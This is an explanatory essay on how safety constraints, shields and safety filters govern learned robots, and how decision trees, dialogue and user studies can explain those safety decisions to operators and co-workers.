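# Explaining the safe behaviour of learned robots to the people who use them

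## How a learned robot is kept safe and what its user needs to understand

A learned robot gets its behaviour from training, whereas an older industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed. In reinforcement learning, a widely used kind of training, the robot tries actions, receives a score, and over many attempts settles on the actions that score well. Because the robot makes errors in this process, engineers who want to run it near people add constraints, which are limits it must respect whatever its task, such as a minimum distance to any person. The constraints make the robot slow down, stop or go another way. Its end users are the people who operate it, supervise it or work beside it but did not build or train it. They see the robot slow down or stop but usually do not see why.

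Researchers now try to explain a robot's safe behaviour to its users through words, pictures or the motion itself. Judging that work requires knowing roughly how the safety constraints operate, because what a robot can truthfully explain depends on which part of its software enforces them. It also requires deciding what counts as a user having understood.

### Reward, cost and policy

At every step, the robot is in some *state* (its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an *action*, such as driving forward at 1 m/s. It then receives a *reward*, a number the designer assigns to outcomes. The *policy* is the learned rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. It is often a neural network, so people can't read the rule directly from it. The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time.

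Many methods use the *Q-value*, which is the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes a given action in its present state and follows its policy afterwards. When a delivery robot meets a person standing in a hospital corridor, driving on might have a Q-value of 8 and waiting a Q-value of 6, because waiting delays the delivery. The robot would then drive on. Neither Q-value reflects the risk to the person unless the designer included that risk in the reward.

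The designer could subtract points when the robot comes too close to someone. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes this "reward shaping" as one of three routes to safety, along with adding a separate cost and blocking unsafe actions as they arise. Reward shaping doesn't guarantee safety, since even a fully trained agent may still choose an unsafe action. Other points can also outweigh the penalty, so the robot will brush past someone if doing so loses it 3 points but saves it 4.

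Constrained reinforcement learning therefore keeps two accounts. Alongside the reward, the robot collects a *cost*, a number recorded whenever it breaks a constraint, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at each step t, and d is the limit. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an expected value, and it matters more to a user than it looks. Say the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every second it spends within half a metre of somebody, with a limit of 2 per trip. A policy that keeps well clear on nine trips and crowds a patient for 20 seconds on the tenth meets that limit exactly. A nurse who hears that the robot "respects a limit on closeness" is unlikely to picture this.

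### Where the safety sits

The constraint can be built into the policy by training it on reward and cost together. A common method is to train on the reward minus a weight times the cost, and to raise the weight for as long as the robot exceeds its cost limit. In the corridor, suppose driving on has an expected future cost of 0.5 and waiting has one of 0.1. A weight of 10 then lowers the value of driving on from 8 to 3 and the value of waiting from 6 to 5, so the robot waits. After training, however, a typical policy network just outputs "wait", and nothing in the running robot marks this as a safety decision. The user sees a robot standing still and can't tell whether it is being safe, lost or broken. Anyone explaining the pause has to reconstruct the reason afterwards, so the main worry is *fidelity*, how closely an explanation matches what the robot actually does.

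Another approach is to give the robot a second policy whose only job is to get it out of danger. The task policy controls the robot until a risk estimate, which may be trained separately, crosses a threshold. The safety policy then takes over. This handover is at least an event that can be reported, with a specific time and risk value. Without such a report, the user sees a robot that was carrying linen suddenly back away, but cannot see the risk estimate that triggered the change.

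Safety can also be enforced outside the policy. A *shield* blocks or replaces actions judged too risky before the robot carries them out. It uses a written specification of what must not happen and a model of the environment to calculate how likely each action is to violate that specification. Some shields give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, while others override the policy's choice if it is too risky. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these two methods, masking and replacement, from projection, which swaps an unsafe action for a safe one close to it. A *safety filter* works similarly for continuous motion, changing a command only as much as needed to stay within a constraint.

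An outer layer is the easiest of these arrangements to explain because its rule is explicit. If the shield replaces the policy's action, an explanation can also compare the action the policy chose with the one the robot performed, though the user sees only the second. If the shield instead lists the permitted actions in advance, there is no overruled action to compare. In one demonstration in *Communications of the ACM*, a simulated delivery drone learned its route in wind, either without a shield or with one of this second kind. Without a shield, it took the shortest and narrowest path between buildings. With shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash, it flew slightly farther from the walls, and with one that allowed no risk, it went all the way around a building. A customer watching that last flight would see the detour but not its cause, a risk threshold that somebody set before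 training began.

A shield also depends on the accuracy of its model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a shield offers no protection in a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless, and that it cannot ensure that a camera system recognises an object correctly. A user who has to supervise the robot therefore needs to know that they may not be safe even when the shield is on.

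### A safety filter in numbers

Suppose a robot stands 2 m from a person and must keep 0.5 m away. Let h be the margin in metres, which is the distance minus 0.5. The filter limits the robot's approach speed to h metres per second. At 2 m, h is 1.5, so the robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s. At 0.8 m, it may approach at only 0.3 m/s. The table shows what happens when the robot's policy commands a steady 1.0 m/s towards the person.

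| Distance | Margin h | Fastest approach allowed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s, command unchanged |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s, command unchanged |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

This is a simple case of what engineers call a control barrier function. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the general form, in which the margin may shrink quickly while it is large but must not shrink at all once it reaches zero. For the robot here, the rule is ḣ ≥ −γh, where h is the margin, ḣ is the rate at which it changes, and γ is 1 per second.

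A bystander sees none of this. The robot approaches at walking pace, starts to slow at 1.5 m, a full metre before it reaches the half-metre limit, and takes about 2.3 seconds to cover a stretch that it would have crossed in 0.9 at full speed. Where it starts to slow depends on γ, which an engineer chose. With γ set to 2, the same robot keeps its full speed until it is 1 m away. Both versions keep to the same half-metre limit, so even a person who knows the limit cannot predict from it when the robot will slow down.

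Real filters are even harder to interpret because people move and robots cannot change speed at once. If the person steps towards the robot at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.8 m away, the margin would shrink too fast even if the robot stood still, so the filter makes it back away at 0.2 m/s. Derajić calculates that a heavy robot braking at 0.5 m/s² needs 2.25 m to stop from 1.5 m/s (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration), but at 2 m from the person it has only 1.5 m of margin. The simple rule is therefore unsafe for such a robot, and a proper filter has to account for speed as well as distance. With that filter, the robot will seem to an onlooker to slow even earlier and with even less reason.

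It is easy to set up a case where a safety filter makes a robot look polite to anyone watching, even though it has been told to drive on regardless of what is in front of it. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), researchers gave a robot a constant command to drive straight ahead at 0.75 m/s. In a library, the filter made the robot slow down and wait for a person to cross. In a lobby, it turned the robot away from a wall and stopped it for someone walking by.

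When a robot slows down to avoid people, they may see it as hesitant rather than cautious. Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, had 111 people work with a robot arm that either slowed down or sped up while avoiding them. Participants rated the slowing arm as more hesitant (about 2.5 against 2.2 on a four-point scale), and also as weaker, more fragile and rougher. The distance the arm kept made little difference to these impressions, and neither factor changed the reported workload. The arm followed a planned trajectory rather than a learned policy, and nobody asked participants what they thought the slowing meant, so the experiment measured their impressions but not their understanding. The result still complicates a suggestion by Gu and colleagues that a robot should show hesitation gestures when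 it is uncertain, because a robot slowed by a filter may look hesitant when its software is not uncertain about anything.

### Who asks, and for what kind of answer

An *operator*, who gives the robot its commands and can override it, wants to know whether it is holding back because of a rule or a fault, and whether it is all right to continue. A *supervisor* may be watching several robots from another room, and mainly needs to know which of them needs attention and, over a week, whether a limit is set wrongly. The *co-worker* at the next bench gives no commands, but needs to know where the arm will go next and whether the robot has detected them. The *lay owner* of a household robot has no training and no colleague to ask, and may want to know why it will not enter the kitchen. None of these people is trying to debug the network, and Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects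 Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an explanation that helps a researcher find faulty behaviour is not suitable for adjusting an end user's trust.

The robot from the table illustrates the main kinds of explanation. A *local explanation* accounts for one decision in one situation, such as "the robot is moving at 0.3 m/s because a person is 0.8 m away". A *global explanation* describes behaviour across situations, such as "the closer a person is, the slower the robot approaches, and it never approaches within half a metre". The operator in a hurry needs a local explanation, while the co-worker who will spend months beside the robot probably needs a global one.

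A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason a robot took one action instead of another. For example, the robot drives at 0.3 m/s instead of the requested 1.0 m/s because 1.0 m/s would break the speed rule at its current distance from a person. A *counterfactual explanation* describes what the robot would do if the situation were different. For example, if the person stood 1.5 m away, the robot would drive at the full 1.0 m/s. With an explicit filter, such answers can be calculated directly, but with a neural network someone has to search for them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to generate a state similar to the present one in which the policy would act differently. Controlled studies found that these explanations can improve people's understanding, but researchers had tested the technique only in simplified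 settings such as grid worlds and Atari games, which are very different from a corridor with people in it.

### What a study can measure

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to measure *satisfaction* by asking people whether they liked it and felt they understood it. Gyevnar and Towers complain that some research on explaining reinforcement learning doesn't consult people at all, and that the research that does often measures only satisfaction. They would rather have participants use the explanation, for example to predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or say what would have to change for it to act differently.

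People's ratings of their own understanding can be unrelated to how well they understand an agent. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. They gave 100 people explanations of four types and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. People were right 53.0% of the time with video clips of the agent in similar situations from its training, 34.9% with a description of expected future rewards, 28.7% with a sentence naming the next action, and 22.5% with a heat map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent. Their accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found the task or how well they said they understood the explanation. With the next-action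 sentences, accuracy fell as confidence rose. The study used online participants and a game, but there is no obvious reason why self-ratings would be more trustworthy with a robot.

*Predictability* is how well an observer can tell what the robot will do next, and *legibility* is how well they understand why it is moving as it is. Researchers on robot motion use *legibility* more narrowly. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) describes motion as legible if it lets an observer guess the robot's goal early, often because the robot exaggerates its path towards it, and as predictable if it is what someone who already knows the goal would expect. An efficient straight path is predictable but may be quite illegible. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) adds *explicable behaviour*, which matches what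 the user expects of the robot for the task. A filtered robot can fail on all of these at once, because the filter changes its motion but not its goal, so the two no longer fit.

Lee and See (2004) define *trust* as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when things are uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Work on robot teams such as *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) still uses this definition. *Reliance* is behaviour, what a person does with the robot's decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system at the right moments. *Over-reliance* is following the system when it is wrong, *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right, and *appropriate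 reliance* is recognising whether it is right or wrong and acting accordingly.

In an invented example, a warehouse robot sets off 100 times in a day. The way is clear 95 times, and the other 5 times someone is crouching where the sensors miss them. At first the operator is wary and presses stop 14 times, on 4 of the 5 dangerous starts and 10 of the harmless ones. Then the robot gets a friendly explanation screen, and the operator's trust goes up. The next day, with the same mix of starts, the operator presses stop only once, on a dangerous start. A questionnaire would show an improvement, as would a count of right decisions, which rises from 89 to 96, but the number of dangerous starts that nobody catches also rises, from one to four.

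*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) reports a similar result from an experiment in which a guide robot led 42 volunteers, mostly students, to a meeting room. For some, it first went to the wrong room and drove in circles; for others, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway. The robot pointed to an exit at the back, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had come in by, and they followed it however badly it had performed before. Only obvious errors during the emergency made people question the robot, and some followed it even then. A hidden researcher was steering it, so the result concerns people's readiness to follow a robot, regardless of what controls it. An explanation that raises trust makes things worse for people who already trust a robot this much, so it is a little worrying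 that *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* closes by asking whether shields can be explained "in ways that increase trust".

The measure closest to safety is *correct intervention*, meaning whether a person stops or overrides the robot in time when they should, and otherwise leaves it alone. Experiments on advice provide little evidence about timing. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made their own decision, saw the system's advice, and could then revise. The operator of a moving robot has no such pause. Suppose the filtered robot loses track of the person and carries on at 1.0 m/s. An operator who knows the rule expects it to have slowed to 0.5 m/s at a distance of 1 m, and can see that it hasn't. The operator then has half a second to intervene before the robot comes within half a metre of the person.

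## A safety shield explained with decision trees

An operator can catch a failing speed filter only because its rule fits in one sentence. Few shields have a rule that short. Software computes a shield by going through every situation in a model of the robot's surroundings and recording which actions are acceptable in each, so the result is a lookup table. The table for a simulated car on a three-lane highway has 232,216 entries. An operator who wondered why the car would not accelerate could look up its current situation and see that acceleration is not permitted, but the table would not give the reason.

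*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger et al., 2025) replaces this table with a set of smaller decision trees. A *decision tree* is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest object is less than 5 m away. Each answer leads to another question or to a *leaf*, which holds the result. Engineers already used such trees to describe controllers that take one fixed action in each situation. A shield is harder to describe because it can permit several actions at once. The highway car has up to five actions, so a leaf may hold any of 31 combinations, and two situations can share a leaf only if the shield permits exactly the same actions in both.

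### The risk of an action

The method needs only the model and the safety specification that the shield itself uses. The model is a Markov decision process, which means that it has a finite list of states and gives, for each action in each state, the probability of every possible next state. The specification might be that the robot must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. From these the software calculates

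$$\text{risk}(s,h)=\min_{\pi}\Pr(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps of } s),$$

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\cdot \text{risk}(s',h-1),$$

where s is the present state, a an action, s′ a possible next state, and h the *horizon*, the number of steps to look ahead. The minimum runs over every policy π the robot could follow. In words, the risk of a state is the probability of a violation if the robot does the safest thing at every step from now on. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by how likely each one is.

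Suppose the hospital delivery robot could drive past a person standing in the corridor. With probability 0.9 the person stays put, and the robot ends up in a state with a risk of 0.01. With probability 0.1 the person steps out, which raises the risk to 0.5. Driving past therefore has a risk of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. The designer sets a threshold, ε, and an action counts as safe if its risk is no higher than ε. The shield lets the robot pass if ε is 0.075, but not if it is 0.05.

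A user could easily misread the word "safe" here. The calculation assumes that the robot will behave as safely as possible after this one action, but the learned policy can take another slightly risky action at each later step. If the robot can repeat an action that has a 5% chance of causing a collision, a shield with a threshold of 7.5% allows it every time, and after ten repetitions the chance of a collision is about 40%.

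*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that shields which judge each action separately do not keep the overall probability of an accident below a limit. It also proves that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some safe policies. A shield can base its decisions only on the path the robot actually takes, but the overall risk also depends on what the robot would have done on other paths. Rieder and colleagues' shield judges actions separately, an approach that goes back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). They set the threshold to zero in their highway and aircraft tests, so there were no small risks to add up.

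The threshold also sorts the robot's states into four classes.

| Class of state | Risk of the available actions | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All within the threshold | Every action |
| Critical | Some within it, some above | Only the actions within it |
| Dangerous | All above it, but no violation yet | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | The violation has already happened | Nothing |

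If driving past is the riskiest thing the hospital robot can do in that corridor, its state is labelled safe at a threshold of 0.075 and critical at 0.05. The label a supervisor sees therefore depends partly on how much risk somebody decided to accept. For dangerous states, an engineer could instead choose a fixed fallback, such as braking or landing.

### From a risky situation to a forbidden action

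Rieder and colleagues explain the shield at three levels, from general to specific. In their example, a car is at position 3, an object is ahead of it at position 7, and a human operator wants to know why the car may not keep its speed.

Level 1 is a decision tree that sorts every state into one of the four classes. The software builds it before the robot starts work. In the example, the object is 4 m away, and the tree classifies distances between 3 m and 10 m as critical. The operator learns that some actions are off limits because of the distance.

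A Level 2 tree covers only the states that share a leaf of the Level 1 tree, and its leaves list the permitted actions. Here, the car may only brake at distances below 5 m, but it may also keep its speed at longer distances. The operator can see from the tree that the car has to brake at 4 m and, as a counterfactual explanation, that it could have kept its speed at 6 m. For a dangerous state, the Level 2 tree gives the conditions under which each action is the least risky.

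Level 3 is an *execution tree*, whose branches are possible sequences of events. The software builds the tree for the case where the robot takes the forbidden action and then the safest action at every later step. It finds the most likely sequences that end in a violation and adds them until their combined probability passes the threshold. Sequences that begin the same way share a branch. In the example, keeping the speed takes the car to position 5, which is 2 m from the object. From there, the distance falls to zero within two steps even if the car brakes.

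Only this last tree gives what most people would call a reason. An operator who sees in the Level 2 tree that 4 m is below the 5 m limit can predict what the car will be allowed to do, but does not know why the limit is 5 m and not 3 m. The execution tree explains this by showing how the forbidden action can lead to a crash. The explanation is contrastive, and it is fair to the forbidden action because it assumes the robot acts as cautiously as possible afterwards and shows that the risk is still too high.

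Chance makes the execution tree harder to read. In Frozen Lake, a standard test environment, an agent must cross a grid of slippery tiles to a goal without falling into a hole. Each move has a 5% chance of taking it in the wrong direction. The agent learned to complete the task only with a shield; without one, it learned to stay near its starting point. Rieder and colleagues set the threshold at 0.075 and put no limit on the horizon. Their Level 1 tree classifies tiles concisely by their distances to the holes. One Level 2 tree, for dangerous tiles, amounts to moving east if there is enough room before a hole in that direction, and otherwise heading for the nearest safe tile.

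At position (6, 7), the shield forbids the agent to move north. The execution tree for that move includes sequences in which the agent falls in, and their combined probability is 0.08, just over the threshold. A slip on any one move has a probability of only 0.05, so the tree includes several ways of falling, and a reader has to add up their probabilities to see why the move is forbidden. The 0.08 is a lower bound on the risk because the search stops as soon as it has enough evidence. A user also can't learn from the tree why 7 falls in 100 would be acceptable but 8 are not.

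### How much smaller the trees are

Rieder and colleagues measured a tree's size by counting its nodes, both questions and leaves. Besides Frozen Lake, they used two- and three-lane highways and two models of a taxiing aircraft. On the highways, the car had to keep 20 m from other vehicles. The aircraft had to stay within 0.8 m of the centreline and 20° of the right heading.

| Test | Entries in the lookup table | Nodes in one tree for the whole shield | Nodes in the Level 1 tree | Nodes in a Level 2 tree (average) |
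|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft, model 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing aircraft, model 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The hierarchy helps most in the largest case, where a user reads 57 nodes and then about 45, instead of the single tree's 555. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for this case, just under 70 and 36.) Rieder and colleagues describe their trees as several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield. This is true here, but most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a single tree, which is about 400 times smaller. The Level 1 tree is about ten times smaller than the single tree.

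In the small cases the hierarchy gains little or nothing. On the two-lane highway with fixed speed, the Level 1 tree is as large as the single tree, so a user who goes on to Level 2 reads 10 nodes instead of 7. With three lanes and fixed speed, the two levels total 19.5 nodes and the single tree has 18. For the second aircraft model, the figures are 38 and 37. Some Level 2 trees can also be much larger than the average. With two lanes and variable speed, the Level 2 average of 33 comes from one tree of 81 nodes and others that are small. A user who needs the large tree reads 90 nodes over the two levels, not far short of the 113 in the single tree.

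Comparing node counts also exaggerates how much the hierarchy helps a person who wants one answer, because that person follows only a single path through each tree. A balanced tree of 555 nodes has 278 leaves, and reaching one takes eight or nine questions. Going through balanced trees of 57 and 45 nodes in turn takes eight to ten. Real trees are lopsided, so the true numbers will differ, but the hierarchy probably helps more by giving an overview and letting people stop after Level 1 than by shortening answers.

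The trees get larger when the surroundings are more cluttered. On random Frozen Lake grids with holes covering about 4% of the area, the trees stayed small even when the grid was very large. They grew when holes covered 20% of the area, because a tile surrounded by several holes tends to be dangerous rather than critical, and the boundary between those classes becomes complicated. A crowded hospital ward would presumably resemble the second kind of grid.

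Learning a Level 2 tree took one to four seconds on a laptop. That is too slow for an operator who has half a second to intervene, but an engineer could compute these trees in advance.

### Small trees and human understanding

Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and call their results comprehensible on that basis. They ran no user study, so they have no evidence on whether people like the trees, or whether the trees help people predict or supervise the robot better. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), which simplifies trees extracted from a robot's policy, also has no user study. It counts leaves and concludes that controlled user studies remain necessary.

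The size of a decision tree is a plausible stand-in for how hard it is to interpret. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, observe that it is hard to imagine anyone finding a tree of 5,000 nodes as easy to interpret as a tree of five. They then tested what slows people down. Participants read sets of rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, and used them to work out or check a system's recommendations. The analysis covered 367 people across six experiments, all of whom had passed practice questions. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each newly defined concept added about six. Neither had a clear effect on accuracy. Compared with predicting a recommendation, people found it harder to say whether an answer would change if one fact were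 different, and they made more mistakes.

This is a problem for the highway trees, because they owe much of their small size to newly defined concepts. Their questions, which computer scientists call *predicates*, include the distance that will be left before the car enters the 20 m buffer if it accelerates now. If Lage and colleagues' figures carried over, such a predicate would have to save its reader about six lines to be worth having on a first reading. An operator who used it every day would presumably stop needing the extra effort to understand it. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with the original, acknowledges that comprehensibility depends on the complexity of the predicates as well as the size of the tree, but it still measures size.

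The closest thing to a user test of such trees is an online experiment with 231 people, reported in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024). The researchers showed participants a simulated highway car and explained its policy as a decision tree, plain text, simplified text or program code. Participants predicted the car's next actions in four short scenes, first without the explanation and then with it. Those who had the tree got about one more scene right than those who had either text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, and no format significantly changed their trust.

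Tambwekar and Gombolay found that people with little experience of computer science did relatively better with the simplified text than with the tree, which is awkward for anyone designing for end users. Only 46 of the participants reported any computer science experience, so it isn't obvious how this fits with the tree's overall lead. The experiment also only partly supports using trees to explain a shield. The tree participants saw was three questions deep, with 15 nodes, about a quarter the size of the largest Level 1 tree. It also described what the car would do, whereas a shield's tree describes only what the car is allowed to do.

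### What the trees leave out

That difference matters whenever the shield permits more than one action. Suppose the hospital robot stops in a state that the Level 1 tree classes as safe. The user learns from the tree that the shield did not cause the stop, which is useful to know before calling a technician. But the cause lies in the policy network, which the trees do not cover. Similarly, if the car in the example brakes at 6 m, where it could also have kept its speed, the Level 2 tree does not explain why. It also cannot show whether the shield made any difference, because this shield lists the permitted actions in advance.

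The trees put every state in the model in the right class, so they explain the shield with perfect fidelity, which trees that only approximate a learned policy cannot do. How accurately they describe the world depends on the model. On the three-lane highway with variable speed, the threshold was zero, yet the shielded car still crashed a small number of times in training because the model did not quite match the simulator. At some point before each crash, the trees would have presented an action as free of risk when it wasn't. An execution tree would not have revealed the error either, since the software draws it from the same model. An operator who had found the trees clear and correct every time before would have had little reason to step in.

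The model must also have a finite number of states, which suits a grid or a simplified highway better than an arm moving near someone's hands. Engineers can divide continuous motion into cells, but the number of cells grows quickly. An arm with six joints and only ten recorded positions for each has a million states, not counting its speed or the person's position. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions, turning a shield for a continuous system into an equivalent but more compact decision tree. This solves only part of the problem, because someone must first compute the shield for the full grid.

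Finally, somebody has to think of good predicates. The largest Level 1 tree is large because of special cases in which the car can still move to the right-hand lane and brake in time, or switch back to the middle lane. Rieder and colleagues report that a predicate for these cases would shrink the tree drastically, but that writing it takes more knowledge of the domain. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) gives a similar example, a policy for picking fruit whose default tree had 15 layers and was "not particularly helpful". The researchers got a small tree only after they had added suitable predicates by hand and searched for a policy that a small tree could represent. A hospital that buys a robot is unlikely to employ anyone who can do this, so the manufacturer would have to supply the predicates, and it may not know which concepts the nurses use.

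### The plans for improving it

Rieder and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They plan to generate predicates automatically, run a user study, use generative AI to make the explanations clear to non-specialists, and focus on the states that a trained policy visits often.

The tool that Kinská and colleagues released in 2026 makes progress on the predicates by taking them from the model's description, using the conditions under which each action is possible. It can also leave out states that hardly affect the result. In one example, a robot has to reach a repair site on a hillside grid, with a 10% chance of sliding south at each move. An exact tree for its best behaviour has 33 nodes. Removing irrelevant states, such as those the robot never reaches, cuts this to 21 without any loss. If the user accepts a drop of up to 0.001 in the probability of success, a five-node tree is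 enough. It sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the far edge, then down.

Anyone could memorise a tree that short. But it describes a single controller rather than a shield, and it is short because it ignores situations that are unlikely to matter. Such omissions are harder to accept in a safety explanation. The plan to concentrate on frequently visited states has a similar weakness, because people mostly need to step in when something unusual happens, and an explanation of the most common states may leave those situations out.

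The plan to use generative AI should take account of Tambwekar and Gombolay's finding that people rated text as more useful but predicted the car's behaviour better with a tree. A language model that turned the trees into friendly paragraphs might therefore please users but leave them less able to predict what the robot will do. It could also introduce mistakes into an explanation whose main merit is that it matches the shield exactly.

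## Robots that stop or refuse and answer questions about it

A construction worker who finds a robot stopped in front of them, holding a steel beam, is more likely to ask why it stopped than to study a decision tree. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction robot that answers such questions from a record of its own safety decisions. Like the trees that explain a shield, the answers come from the safety layer itself, but the worker gets them on request and they concern the present situation.

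### What the robot records

At every moment the robot keeps a safety state with four parts:

$$S_t=\langle H_t,\,R_t,\,E_t,\,P\rangle.$$

H describes the people nearby (their positions, directions of movement and roles), R describes the robot (its pose, speed and load), and E describes the surroundings, such as objects that block the robot's view. P is the list of safety parameters, including the minimum distance to a person and the minimum confidence the robot needs in what it can see. The subscript t marks the parts that change over time, so P, which is fixed, has none.

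The safety controller works like a shield that overrides the task policy. If the situation breaks a constraint, the controller replaces the proposed action, such as carrying on with the beam, with a safer one. It follows a fixed order of priority if several constraints apply at once. Either way, the robot stores a *decision trace*,

$$D_t=\{S_t,\,u_t,\,C_t\},$$

where u is the action and C is the set of active constraints, meaning the ones that the situation breaks. Every later answer draws on this trace.

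Xu and colleagues write u for both the action the task policy proposes and the action the robot carries out, so the trace stores only one of them. A worker could learn from it that the robot paused while visibility was low, but not whether the robot would have paused anyway. Storing both actions would take almost no extra space.

### Why, why not and what if

The prototype has three rules. The robot stops if a person is closer than the minimum distance, pauses if its visibility confidence falls below the minimum, and switches to manual guidance if a worker stands in a guidance zone beside it. Suppose a worker is 1.2 m away when the minimum is 1.5 m, and visibility confidence is 0.52 when the minimum is 0.6. Both limits appear in the paper, but the combination is hypothetical. The distance and visibility rules both apply, and the robot stops, assuming that stopping outranks pausing.

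| The worker's question | What the software does | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you stop? | Looks up the constraint that triggered the stop | You are 1.2 m away and the limit is 1.5 m |
| Why didn't you carry on? | Checks carrying on against every limit | It would break the distance limit and the visibility limit |
| What if I step back to 2 m? | Changes the distance in a copy of the state and computes the constraints again | The distance is fine, but visibility is still too low, so I would pause |

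The software answers every what-if question with the same P, so workers can use questions to learn the robot's limits but not to relax them.

The example also shows how a true answer can mislead. A worker who hears only that they are too close will step back, expect the robot to move, and find that it doesn't. An answer to "why" should probably list every active constraint, including any that made no difference to the action.

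What-if answers can be wrong because the copied state changes only where the worker's question changes it. For example, a worker who steps back may end up behind a stack of materials, which would reduce visibility. To predict that, the robot would need a model of how its view depends on where people stand, and Xu and colleagues don't describe one.

They call the parameters in P "certified" without saying what the certification consists of. It could involve proofs like those in *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), which presents a safety monitor for human–robot work with computer-checked proofs of its correctness, written in the proof language Lean. The researchers ran the monitor on seven example situations, including a robot working alone, excessive speed or contact force, and an emergency. Proofs like these can guarantee that a monitor responds as specified to the state it receives, but not that the state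 is accurate, for example that the worker really is 1.2 m away.

Xu and colleagues write that questions about safety typically fall into their three types. People's questions for household robots are more varied. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched videos or read reports of robots doing chores. About a tenth were why-questions, and 28% of those named an alternative. What-if questions made up about 4% of all the questions. The largest group, at 21.4%, were requests for details of what the robot had done.

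The participants also rated how important it was for a robot to answer each question. Of the twelve categories, questions about potential problems, most of them what-ifs, rated highest at 4.01 out of 5, and why-questions rated second lowest at 3.58. Few of the scenes showed a robot failing, so people in front of a halted robot may well ask "why" more often. The ratings still suggest that a designer should put at least as much work into answering what-if questions as into answering why-questions, whose answers are easier to look up.

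### The forklift

In the paper's main example, a forklift drives through the robot's field of view. The robot's visibility confidence falls below the minimum, so it pauses. A worker asks why, and the robot answers that something in Zone C is blocking its view. The worker asks whether it was the forklift near the column, and the robot confirms this. When the worker offers to guide it past by hand, the robot recomputes the constraints for that situation and agrees, if the worker stays within one metre on its right side. The worker accepts, and the robot starts to follow.

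In a shorter example, a forklift blocks the robot's line of sight while a worker walks behind stacked materials. The perception software reports a visibility confidence of 0.52, below the required 0.6, so the robot slows down. If the worker asks why, it answers that its sensing confidence dropped below the safe threshold.

These examples don't quite fit the rules. Here the robot slows down in low visibility, but the prototype's rule is to pause, so a worker who had learned the rule might think the robot was faulty. The offer of guidance is harder to reconcile with the rules. Anyone within one metre of the robot is inside the 1.5 m stop distance that Xu and colleagues use elsewhere, so recomputing the constraints should make the robot stop. Visibility should also still be too low, since the forklift hasn't moved. Xu and colleagues state that guidance mitigates the visibility constraint but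 don't explain how.

A real robot could have separately approved limits for guided driving, when it relies on the worker's eyes instead of its cameras. The worker would then need to know that the robot was relying on them to keep watch, but the dialogue doesn't include this information.

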